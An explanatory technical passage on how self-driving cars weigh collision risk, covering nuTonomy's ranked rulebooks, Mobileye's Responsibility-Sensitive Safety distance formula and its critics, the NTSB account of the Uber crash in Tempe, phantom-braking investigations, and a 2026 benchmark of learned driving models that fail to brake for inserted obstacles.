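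In one experiment, nuTonomy's engineers simulated two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead of their test car, a Renault Zoe, one in each lane. Both were moving towards the car at 1 metre a second. The car was going 9.5 metres a second, and the engineers limited its braking so that it could not avoid a collision. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, because that gave it more distance to slow down before it hit the vehicle there. When the rulebook treated collisions that were the car's own fault as worse than those that others caused, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving on the wrong side.

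The second rulebook produced a harder crash that was somebody else's fault. Gerdes's rule would lead to the same outcome, since the driver in the opposite lane had done nothing wrong. But a strict ranking puts avoiding even a scratch that is the car's fault above making a crash that is somebody else's fault less deadly. The Munich formula only discounts the risk to the person responsible, so a severe enough harm to that person can still outweigh a slight harm to an innocent driver.

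A strict ranking also works poorly with probabilities. Two trajectories almost never carry exactly the same risk, so if risk to people came first, the car would always choose the slightly safer one and never consider delay. Trajectories can tie on a rule only if small violations count as zero. One nuTonomy rule, for example, penalizes the gap to a parked car only when it is narrower than a set minimum. The Munich planner, whose four levels are themselves a strict ranking, uses R_max in a similar way, but it still counts the remaining risk below that limit, whereas the nuTonomy rule has no further effect once the gap reaches the minimum.

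Engineers may also merge rules of equal rank into a weighted sum, which brings weights back in. When Censi and colleagues wrote, nuTonomy's software used about 15 rules. They estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including one against scaring farm animals, in roughly a dozen ranked groups. They regard only the safety of people as fixed at the top and think that public regulation, rather than engineers, should settle the other priorities that affect safety and liability. Agreement could be difficult, since road users and policymakers may rank safety, legality and efficiency differently, as *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) points out.

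### Risk from other people's point of view

The Munich planner calculates everybody's risk from its own car's predictions. Tolksdorf and colleagues, from Eindhoven and Ingolstadt, think this misses part of the danger, because other people may have much less information about the car than its planner has. For example, when the car overtakes through a driver's blind spot and cuts in, the driver doesn't know it is there. They also say the planner ignores differences in how badly a collision would hurt each side. This seems to conflict with the planner's harm formula, in which the lighter party undergoes the larger change in speed.

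Their own planner estimates two risks for every pair, the car's risk from the other road user and the other's risk from the car. It can then minimise one of three costs:

- egoistic: J_e = the average of the car's own risks
- altruistic: J_a = the average of the other road users' risks
- collective: J_c = (J_e + J_a) / 2

In every version, the planner also penalises leaving the planned route or the target speed. The team ran it in 683 CommonRoad scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 in merging traffic and 65 from recordings of an American highway. In each scenario, the team tested the egoistic cost function once and the other two at three levels of uncertainty, based on how well other people could predict the car.

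Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The altruistic planner produced the highest total risk, because it put the car at much greater risk without consistently helping others more than the collective planner did. The team also measured progress as the average distance travelled, which the table gives in metres for the middle level of uncertainty.

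| Cost that the planner minimises | Merging | T-junction | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egoistic | 92.55 | 52.33 | 108.95 |
| Collective | 93.75 | 51.81 | 108.90 |
| Altruistic | 94.09 | 47.76 | 107.78 |

Sharing out the risk reduced the car's progress very little, and sometimes increased it. At every level of uncertainty, the distance the collective planner travelled was within 2 per cent of the egoistic planner's. In one merging scenario, the car took a narrow gap when other people could predict it well, and waited for a larger gap when they couldn't.

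These percentages measure the risk that the planner itself estimates and tries to minimise, so some improvement was to be expected. Four-fifths of the scenarios were handmade T-junctions, and the other vehicles didn't react to the car. Models that could estimate how uncertain other people were about the car are still at an early stage, so the team set this uncertainty by hand, using the same level for everyone in a scenario.

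The collective cost also accounts for fairness less than its name suggests. It adds up everybody's risk, as the Munich principle of least total risk does, and has no term for equality or for the worst-off. Minimizing it could therefore put a large risk on one cyclist to spare several drivers a small risk each.

Tolksdorf and colleagues also used the Munich group's prediction network, and found that it often predicted physically impossible movements and was overconfident, especially about the first moments. When a predicted movement exceeded a limit on acceleration, they replaced the prediction with one from a simple model in which the vehicle keeps its speed and rate of turn. An overconfident network's bell curves are too narrow, so a planner that relies on it will underestimate the chance that a cyclist swerves into the car's path, however the planner's principles are weighted.

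## Mobileye's formal rule for keeping a safe distance

The Munich planner relies on predictions of what other people will do. Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies car makers with cameras and driving software, instead uses a rule that sets limits on what a driver may reasonably expect of other road users. The rule keeps the car far enough away to cope with anything within those limits. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) calls it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS.

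### Never causing a crash

Nobody can promise that a self-driving car will never be in a crash. A car in the middle lane of a busy highway can do nothing if the vehicles around it drive into it, and a rule against getting into that position would keep it in the parking lot. The three engineers therefore promise something narrower, that the car will never cause a crash. They start from the duty of care, the legal principle on which Gerdes also built his rule, and turn it into five rules of common sense:

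- do not run into the car ahead;
- do not cut in recklessly;
- treat right of way as something others give you, not something you take;
- be careful where you can't see far;
- avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

Mobileye's researchers wanted a proof of safety because they think test driving can't provide enough evidence. By their figures, an hour of human driving carries a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal crash, and they expect society to want a machine to be a thousand times safer. Showing that on the road would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and the testing would have to start over after every change to the planning software.

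RSS defines one safe distance lengthwise and another sideways. A situation is dangerous only when two cars are too close in both directions. Cars side by side in neighbouring lanes are too close lengthwise, but they are in danger only if one drifts towards the other. Each car must then make a "proper response", which depends on how the danger arose. A car that came up too fast behind another must brake, and a car that drifted sideways must stop drifting. If the other driver fails to respond properly, the fifth rule requires the car to brake or swerve to avoid a collision, provided this doesn't cause another one. Whoever did not respond properly is responsible for the collision.

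RSS can restrict what any planner may do, but it doesn't choose a trajectory itself. The software calculates a separate limit for each nearby road user and applies the strictest. As with the Munich planner's R_max, no amount of delay can justify breaking the limit.

### The following distance

For a car behind another on a straight road, the smallest safe gap is

d = max(0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max))

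where

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear car and the front car;
- ρ is the rear car's response time;
- a is the hardest the rear car may accelerate during that time;
- b_min is the least braking the rear car will then apply;
- b_max is the hardest braking it expects from the front car.

The formula covers the case where the front car brakes at b_max just as the rear car is speeding up. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, by which time its speed is v_r + ρ·a. The third term is its braking distance from that speed. The last term subtracts the front car's braking distance, because the front car also travels some way before it stops.

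Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres a second (45 mph), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 3 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The traffic figures in the last row assume that every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the minimum gap.

| | b_min = 4 m/s² | b_min = 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Distance before the rear car brakes | 10.4 m | 10.4 m |
| Rear car's braking distance | 57.8 m | 28.9 m |
| Front car's braking distance | 25.0 m | 25.0 m |
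| **Smallest safe gap** | **43.2 m** | **14.3 m** |
| Gap in seconds | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| Cars per hour in one lane | about 1,500 | about 3,700 |

The lane carries two and a half times as many cars if b_min is 8 m/s² instead of 4. But a car must brake at b_min or harder whenever the gap falls below the minimum, and braking at 8 m/s² would throw its passengers forward and might surprise the driver behind.

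Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety Unwritten Rules of the Road* presents the first rule as a mathematical version of the two-second rule from driving school, and with a b_min of 4 m/s² the gap is about two seconds. Human drivers often follow more closely. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors consider a 45-metre gap at 30 metres a second (67 mph) too cautious for normal highway driving, but with a b_min of 4 m/s² and the other values unchanged, their formula requires 83 metres at that speed. Getting below 45 metres would require a b_min of nearly 6 m/s².

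The proof that the gap is large enough uses induction. A rear-end crash can happen only in a dangerous situation, and every dangerous situation begins with the gap at its minimum safe length. That length is defined so that a car that responds properly will either restore the gap or stop before it touches the car ahead. The same argument applies to the next dangerous situation, and so on for the whole trip.

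Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found a case in which the formula fails. The formula compares only where the two cars come to rest, which works if the rear car brakes no harder than the front one, as the original proof assumed. Suppose the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front vehicle, perhaps an old truck, can manage only 4. The formula then gives a safe gap of zero, because the rear car would stop well short of where the truck stops. But the car would hit the back of the truck while both were still braking. The corrected formula gives a gap of about 2.4 metres in this example.

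### Why the car can't assume the worst

A more cautious engineer might raise b_max, in case the car ahead has exceptional brakes. If b_max is infinite, the last term of the formula disappears, and the car has to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary. With a b_min of 4, the gap then grows from 43 to 68 metres and the lane carries fewer than 1,000 cars an hour.

A self-driving car that assumed the worst in every direction could not drive at all. It could never pull out of a junction with a building on the corner, because the building might hide another car going fast enough to hit the self-driving car. It also could never pass anyone on a pavement, because any pedestrian might leap into the road.

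Robots in crowds have a similar difficulty, which Trautman and Krause (2010) call the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. Once a crowd is complex enough, the robot's planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops dead or makes needless manoeuvres. Yet *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) points out that a feasible path typically exists. Trautman and Krause argue that the robot freezes because it plans as though nobody will make room for it, and that the predictions of each person's path and the uncertainty about them have little to do with the problem.

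RSS deals with both difficulties. It lets the car rely on some cooperation from other drivers. For example, the car may merge into a gap where the driver behind will have to slow down, as long as he has enough room to do so. A car that waited for a gap where nobody had to adjust would block traffic. RSS also lets the car ignore behaviour it defines as unreasonable, such as braking harder than b_max or approaching a hidden junction far too fast.

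For pedestrians, the limits depend on the street. Someone standing in a residential road has priority, and the car must allow for her to start moving in any direction. If she takes half a second to respond and can speed up or slow down at 2 m/s², the car has to stay half a metre away. For someone running at 10 km/h, the paper gives a distance of about 15 metres, but its formula gives about 5 metres with the same values, so the 15 looks like a mistake.

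A pedestrian waiting at a red light does not have priority, so the car may assume she will stay there and pass at normal speed. If she steps out while the car can still stop, it must stop. If she steps out too late for the car to stop and it hits her, the car is not responsible under RSS. A similar assumption about pedestrians hidden behind parked cars is relevant to the Santa Monica collision.

IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), a presentation by the engineering body that later turned this idea into a standard, asks the same question of human drivers: do they expect a pedestrian to jump into the road at any moment? Most presumably don't, or they would drive very slowly past every bus stop. But drivers also look for a ball or a distracted child and slow down when they see one. A fixed limit applies equally to everyone on the pavement unless engineers write further rules.

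One of these assumptions can lead to a crash for which nobody is responsible. The self-driving car is allowed to assume that the vehicle ahead is keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front of it. If that vehicle swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary car, and there is traffic alongside, the self-driving car may be unable to avoid hitting the stationary car. The self-driving car made a permitted assumption, and the driver who swerved did not touch anyone. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that no one is clearly to blame, and they can rule out this crash only if everybody on the road follows RSS.

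### What the proof depends on

The 2017 paper proves that no collisions can occur if every road user follows the rules. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) makes clear that the proof needs the other vehicles to satisfy the constraints as well as the car itself, which real traffic doesn't guarantee. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses formal verification to re-examine part of the mathematics, and gives proofs for two cars travelling in the same direction and for two approaching each other in one lane. This makes an error in the algebra less likely, but the result still depends on the assumptions.

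Small departures from the assumptions can matter. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the car with the 14-metre gap could hit it at up to about 9 metres a second, or 20 mph. A car with the 43-metre gap would still avoid a crash, because it could brake harder than the 4 m/s² it had committed to. The longer gap takes up more road, but it leaves room for error in the assumptions.

Koopman and colleagues list many ways the guess about braking can go wrong. Owners fit better brakes or tyres, and drivers press the pedal with different strength. The car's own brakes may be hot, wet or worn. Slopes and bends also reduce the grip available for stopping. At 20 metres a second, a car would need a gap of about 217 metres if it had to allow for ice under its own tyres, with a b_min of 1 m/s², and dry road under the car ahead. Koopman and colleagues doubt that people would want a car that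 always allowed for such conditions.

They propose dividing the operating domain into small regions, such as dry and flat or icy and steep, each with its own limits and proof. The car has to judge which region it is in. This is an improvement because engineers can concentrate on one uncertain judgment instead of dozens, but the proof still holds only if that judgment is right. One of the three, Jack Weast, worked for Intel, which was testing RSS with Mobileye, so the criticism didn't come entirely from outsiders.

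The proof also assumes that the car detects what is there, and perception errors were central to the Uber crash in Tempe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest using three detection systems, each based on a different technology, and deciding by majority whether a situation is dangerous. If each system makes a safety-critical error with probability p in an hour, the majority makes one with probability at most 6cp², where c measures how much the systems tend to fail together and is 1 if they fail independently. With p at 1 in 100,000 and c at 1, this bound is 0.6 in a billion, within the researchers' target of 1 in a billion. They conclude that testing each system needs only about 100,000 hours of data instead of a billion.

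But 100,000 hours of testing can't establish that c is close to 1. Two independent systems of this quality would fail together about once in 10 billion hours, so the testers would almost certainly see no joint failures whether c was 1 or 100. If c is 100, the bound is 60 times the target. Mobileye argues that radar and cameras fail for different reasons, which is plausible, but this part of the safety case is an engineering judgment and not a proof.

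### When a collision is unavoidable

RSS has no rule for choosing whom to hit. In *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, Mobileye's chief executive, Shashua (2017), explains that a car may break traffic law to avoid a collision, for example by crossing a solid line, but may not swap one collision for another that looks less severe. In the tunnel problem, the car would therefore brake without swerving into the wall, as Davnall recommends. On Lin's freeway, it would hit the couch rather than the SUV.

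Shashua's reason is that the car can't judge severity reliably, because there might be a baby in the back seat of the vehicle it swerves into. This is not very convincing, since there might equally be a baby in the vehicle it hits by staying in its lane. Gerdes defends much the same behaviour on the better ground that the driver in the next lane did nothing to create the danger. Mobileye chose not to let cars trade one collision for another, but Shashua says that if society wanted this, RSS could allow it and hold whoever started the chain of events responsible for all of it.

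The rule also doesn't take into account how hard the car hits someone. Suppose a pedestrian crosses against a red light 30 metres ahead of a car doing 20 metres a second, with traffic on both sides. The car covers 10 metres before it responds. If it then brakes at 8 m/s², it hits her at about 9 metres a second. If it brakes at only 4 m/s², it hits her at more than 15 metres a second. It can't avoid her in either case, so it isn't responsible under RSS. The fifth rule requires extra effort only when that will prevent the crash, so nothing in the definitions requires the harder braking, which might save her life. A sensible planner would brake fully anyway, but only because its cost function penalises a harder impact.

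Gerdes had RSS in mind when he pointed out that a car with no rule for a dilemma will still do something when it faces one. But he also told Stanford HAI that his own duty-of-care rules start to look rather like RSS once engineers write them as margins around the car.

Some critics said that RSS protects manufacturers from liability more than it protects people from crashes. Shashua replied that human judgment includes avoiding accidents as well as blame, and that the model reflects this. The fifth rule supports him, but only until a crash becomes unavoidable. He also challenged critics to find a crash in which RSS assigns blame contrary to common sense. Mobileye had found none among 37 scenarios that the US road safety agency uses to classify some 6 million crashes. Agreement with common sense about blame would be useful in court, but it doesn't show how many of those crashes a car with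 RSS would have avoided.

Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* makes stronger claims. It states that a car with RSS will never cause an accident, and that such cars should be responsible for accidents at one-thousandth the rate of human drivers. The first claim doesn't account for the sensor, hardware and software failures that the 2017 paper lists. The second restates that paper's target as a belief.

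### Later versions and the IEEE standard

Mobileye also adapted the rule for cars with human drivers. Ordinary automatic emergency braking acts when the time to collision, the gap divided by the difference in speed, falls to a second or two. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018) point out in *Vision Zero* that if a car is doing 10 metres a second and the car ahead 9.99, a system set to two seconds won't brake even when the gap is only 3 centimetres. Their alternative starts braking as soon as the gap is unsafe by the RSS standard, but increases the force gradually. Because a false alarm then causes only a gentle slowing, engineers can make the system more sensitive, so that it misses fewer hazards and also works at high speed.

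Starting to brake more gently requires a longer gap. With both cars at 20 metres a second, a maximum braking of 4 m/s² and the same b_max as before, the formula in *Vision Zero* gives a gap of 44 metres if braking builds up by 2 m/s² every second. The gap is 62 metres if braking builds up by 1 m/s² every second.

The three authors estimate, based on what existing sensors can detect, that their system would eliminate about 99 per cent of front-to-rear crashes. For comparison, they cite an insurers' study that counted crashes on real roads and found that cars with collision warnings and emergency braking had 64 per cent fewer front-to-rear crashes with injuries.

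Other researchers use RSS to assess driving systems or to build them. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) searches simulations for failures and uses RSS to classify the car's response at each step, which helps identify which crashes the car could have prevented. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024) builds a planner around an extended version of the rules, and *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies them to driving functions that run on computers outside the car. Any delay in the connection would lengthen ρ. In the example with a b_min of 4, another tenth of a second adds nearly 4 metres to the gap.

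Koopman and colleagues reported in 2019 that Intel and Mobileye's test fleet was using RSS. In *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, Mobileye promises to build the rules into every autonomous vehicle that it and its partners put on the road, and says it hopes the rest of the industry will adopt them.

The industry has adopted the idea of stated assumptions, though not RSS itself. IEEE standard 2846, published in April 2022, defines the minimum assumptions about other road users' foreseeable behaviour that a developer has to consider in a set of traffic scenarios. Weast had chaired the group that wrote it, and IEEE (2022) reported that by June Francesca Favaro of Waymo was acting chair and Kevin Gay of Uber was secretary. IEEE's working group states that the standard doesn't cover errors of perception and prediction or guarantee the safety of the whole system.

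The 2017 paper proposed that regulators set the parameter values, since these determine what every driver may assume about the others. IEEE instead published a second document, 3321-2024, which, according to IEEE (2024), describes ways to find and validate suitable values. Both IEEE documents deal with the behaviour of other road users, such as how hard the car ahead might brake. That scope leaves b_min to the developer, although changing b_min reduced the gap from 43 metres to 14.

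## The Uber crash in Tempe and the cost of false alarms

Mobileye's proof of safety assumes that the car detects what is in front of it. An Uber test car did detect Elaine Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. But its software kept misclassifying her, and when it calculated that a collision was imminent, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber's engineers had added that delay because they were worried about false alarms.

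Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across a main road, more than 100 metres from the nearest crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its automated driving system. It was going about 45 mph, the speed limit, on a route that Uber's test cars had driven roughly 50,000 times. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

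### How the software classified her

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
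| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its path |

The car slowed slightly at the end because it was approaching a right turn at the next junction, not because of Herzberg.

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its class and its earlier positions. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would normally travel along its lane. It treated an object classed as "other" as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the way. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its earlier positions. A few consecutive positions would have shown that Herzberg was walking across the road from left to right. Because her class kept changing, the software predicted that she would either stand still or move along the next lane in the same direction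 as the car.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, she was partly in the car's lane. The planner plotted a path past her on the right, the side she was walking towards, and 0.3 seconds later that path was no longer possible.

A correct classification would have helped, but perhaps not enough. Uber hadn't included jaywalking among the possible goals of a pedestrian, so the software could predict that she would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had tracked her continuously as a pedestrian and measured her speed. Yet Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, and the operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them.

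### The second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a jerk above 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. Uber called this action suppression.

If the hazard was still there after the second was up, the car braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that would prevent the collision. If it would not, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, even when braking hard would have made the impact less severe. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, written from documents released before the final report, reports that the alert sounded when the suppression began. According to the final report, it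 sounded at the end of the suppression, 0.2 seconds before impact.

Removing the suppression alone would probably not have prevented the crash. When the one-second suppression began, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and going 43 mph. With a jerk limit of 5 m/s³, the brakes take more than a second to reach 7 m/s², so even if the car had started braking at once, it would have hit her at over 30 mph instead of 39. After the crash, Uber raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. With that limit, braking at once would have reduced the impact speed to a little over 20 mph. By Davnall's figures, a difference of that size greatly changes a pedestrian's risk of death, so the jerk limit may have mattered as much as the suppression.

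The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's system switched it off whenever the car drove itself, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no mechanism for resolving conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system started braking 1.4 seconds before the original impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. The car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, which favours Volvo's system, but a British research centre, Thatcham Research, repeated the scene on a track with a crash dummy and found that a standard XC90 either stopped in time or greatly reduced its speed.

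### The operator

The operator had a television show streaming on her phone for the whole trip, and she spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down towards the phone. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact, looked up about 1 second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash.

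The NTSB found that the probable cause was "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" and the automated driving system, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed three contributing failures by Uber, which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture: poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. It also cited as factors that Herzberg, whose blood contained a high level of methamphetamine, crossed outside a crosswalk, and that Arizona did too little to oversee testing. The board does not assign legal blame.

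Putting the operator first is reasonable as an account of that night, but Uber's design made her job hard. She had to notice an emergency without an alert and react within a second or two, on a road she had seen the car handle many times. The NTSB concludes that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring and get worse at it as the machine gets better. Uber stopped putting two people in each car in the autumn of 2017. It seldom checked the videos from the cameras facing its operators, but when it did, between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 operators breaking its rule on phones.

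### When a car should brake

Uber had reason to worry about false alarms. Its test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves since September 2016, and in 25 of these another vehicle had hit the Uber car from behind. The NTSB doesn't record how many of those followed needless braking, but a car that brakes hard for no visible reason is more likely to be hit this way.

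The choice can be put as a sum. Let p be the probability that a hazard is real, M the cost of missing a real hazard and F the cost of a false alarm. If the car carries on, the expected cost is p·M. If it brakes, the expected cost is (1 − p)·F, counting braking for a real hazard as free. It should therefore brake when

p·M > (1 − p)·F

Collecting the terms in p gives p·(M + F) > F, so the threshold is

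p* = F / (F + M)

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, p* is 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent, so the car should brake hard even for things that are almost certainly harmless.

This assumes that braking prevents all of the harm. If it prevents only a share s, the threshold becomes F / (F + s·M). If the car can no longer avoid a pedestrian but braking would still prevent a tenth of the expected harm, the threshold rises to about 1 per cent, which is still very low. Uber's rule against braking hard to soften an unavoidable impact amounts to setting s to zero. Once the hazard is nearly certain, that rule can be justified only if a needless stop is at least as bad as the harm that braking would prevent.

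### Ten needless stops for each real one

A low threshold produces many false alarms because real hazards are rare. Suppose a car passes 10,000 harmless objects, such as plastic bags, shadows and people waiting at the kerb, for every real hazard. Its detector catches 99 per cent of real hazards and raises a false alarm for 0.1 per cent of harmless objects. For each real hazard, the car will brake needlessly 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 times on average. Only 0.99 / 10.99, or about 9 per cent, of the times it brakes will be for a real hazard.

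That is still 90 times the threshold of 0.1 per cent, so by the formula the car is right to brake every time. But its passengers would have about ten pointless emergency stops for each useful one, and many would presumably stop using it.

An engineer could make the detector stricter. The next table compares three invented settings for 10,000 harmless objects and one real hazard, with costs in units of F.

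| Setting | Hazards caught | Needless hard brakes | Cost if M = 1,000F | Cost if M = 100F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 99.9% | 100 | 101 | 100.1 |
| Middle | 99% | 10 | 20 | 11 |
| Strict | 90% | 1 | 101 | 11 |

If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, the middle setting is clearly best. If an operator catches nine out of ten hazards that the software misses, a miss by the software is on average only 100 times as harmful as a false alarm. The strict setting is then as good as the middle one, with a tenth of the needless braking. Uber relied on its operators in much this way. But if the operator is watching television, a miss is again 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, and the strict setting does five times as much harm as the middle one.

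Engineers can also make the software brake only after two detections in a row. If the errors are independent, this cuts needless brakes from 10 to 0.01 for each real hazard, while the detection rate falls only from 99 to 98 per cent. In practice the errors aren't independent, since a shadow looks much the same a tenth of a second later. Some checking is still worthwhile, and the NTSB accepts that briefly suppressing an action may be reasonable in a system under development. It objects to combining such a delay with the rule against braking to soften an impact. The length of the check also matters, because at 43 mph the car travels about 2 metres in a tenth of a second, but nearly 19 in the full second that Uber used.

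After the crash, Uber removed the suppression and let the car brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber and Volvo also found a way to keep Volvo's emergency braking on. When Uber simulated the Tempe crash with the new software, the car recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

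Uber reported no increase in false alarms after these changes. This is weak evidence, because by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. A slow car can usually stop without braking hard, so the old rule would seldom have applied there.

### Phantom braking

Drivers of ordinary cars have complained about the opposite failure, sudden braking for no reason, which they call phantom braking. In February 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, opened an investigation into Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y from the 2021 and 2022 model years. It had received 354 complaints in nine months, and the investigation covered an estimated 416,000 cars, according to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022). These cars had driver assistance, which requires a person to watch the road throughout.

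The agency closed the investigation on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) lists 1,182 complaints to the agency and 25,731 reports from Tesla, in an investigation that had grown to cover 695,000 cars. Without duplicates, these concerned 25,900 cars, nearly 4 per cent of the total. Typically, a car at highway speed lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road, and the driver pressed the accelerator to override the braking.

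Investigators identified no crashes, and the agency cited the low demonstrated hazard as a reason for closing the case. Some of the data were consistent with Tesla's mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla changed the software in February and March 2022, and incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The decline is a rough guide at best, because the agency also found that complaints rose and fell with publicity. It said that closing the case was not a finding that the cars have no defect.

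Honda's false alarms appear to have done more harm. They came from automatic emergency braking, which is meant to act only when a crash is close. By April 2024, NHTSA had received 1,294 consumer complaints about the CR-V and the Accord. From all sources combined, it knew of 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may be related. Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade publication, puts the number of cars at about 3 million and the number of complaints at 2,876, which probably includes reports made to Honda. In April 2024, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a step it has to take before it can demand a recall.

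A second Honda case, covering 295,125 Insights and Passports, reached the same stage in January 2025. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) lists 475 reports, three of which allege a crash. A car-complaints website's entry, *Honda Engineering Analysis EA25002*, shows the case as pending, with no recall. In both cases Honda told the agency that some customers may not have understood the system's limits. Many owners said dealers had called the braking normal.

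So F has to include the risk of a crash as well as discomfort. A needless stop on an empty road frightens the passengers, but with a truck close behind, it can cause a collision. A planner could use a higher F when another vehicle is following closely. But these files don't show how high F should be, because they don't count the crashes that the same braking systems prevented.

### Learned models that don't brake

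Uber's engineers had written their braking rule in code, so they could find and remove it. Many newer systems learn to drive from recordings, and no line of code sets their threshold for braking. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) tested how six such models react when something blocks the road just ahead.

Four of the six are vision-language-action models, which adapt a network trained on images and text so that it produces trajectories. The other two are world-action models, built on networks that generate video. The researchers took 3,228 real driving scenes from one public collection and 1,045 from another, with the car going between 5 and 40 km/h. They inserted a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car into each scene, at the point the moving car's front bumper would reach in 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds. They added only the object and its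 shadow, so any difference between a model's plans for the original and edited scenes must come from the object.

Their main measure is how many more plans are safe when the object is in the model's images than when it isn't. A safe plan avoids any collision that would be the car's fault and, in the first collection, stays on the drivable part of the road. The table gives the improvement in percentage points for that collection, with the object two seconds away.

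| Model | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 8.7 | 17.6 | 28.8 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 8.4 | 12.3 | 22.4 |
| AutoVLA | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| ReCogDrive | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| DriveWAM | 0.1 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| SimWAM | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |

Nvidia's two Alpamayo models did better on the second collection, whose images are closer to their training data, but even in their best case there, 62 per cent of the plans were unsafe. An ordinary object detector found the inserted objects in 99.3 per cent of the front-camera images, so poor visibility can't explain this. Leaving out the cases in which even hard braking would have been too late barely changed the results, so impossible tests don't explain it either.

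The Alpamayo models write out their reasoning before they plan. When the researchers inserted a pedestrian, the models usually wrote that there was one and that the car should slow or stop, but in most cases the trajectory they planned didn't slow the car enough to avoid a collision. This differs from the failure in Tempe, where the software didn't work out what Herzberg was or where she was going.

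The likely reason is again that hazards are rare. Recordings of ordinary driving contain almost no emergency stops, so a model can imitate the recordings very well without learning to make an emergency stop. Two of the models had published versions from successive stages of training. At each stage, their scores for ordinary driving rose and their reactions to hazards got weaker. For ReCogDrive at low speeds, the improvement for a stationary car two seconds away fell from 10.4 points to 4.9 and then to 3.3.

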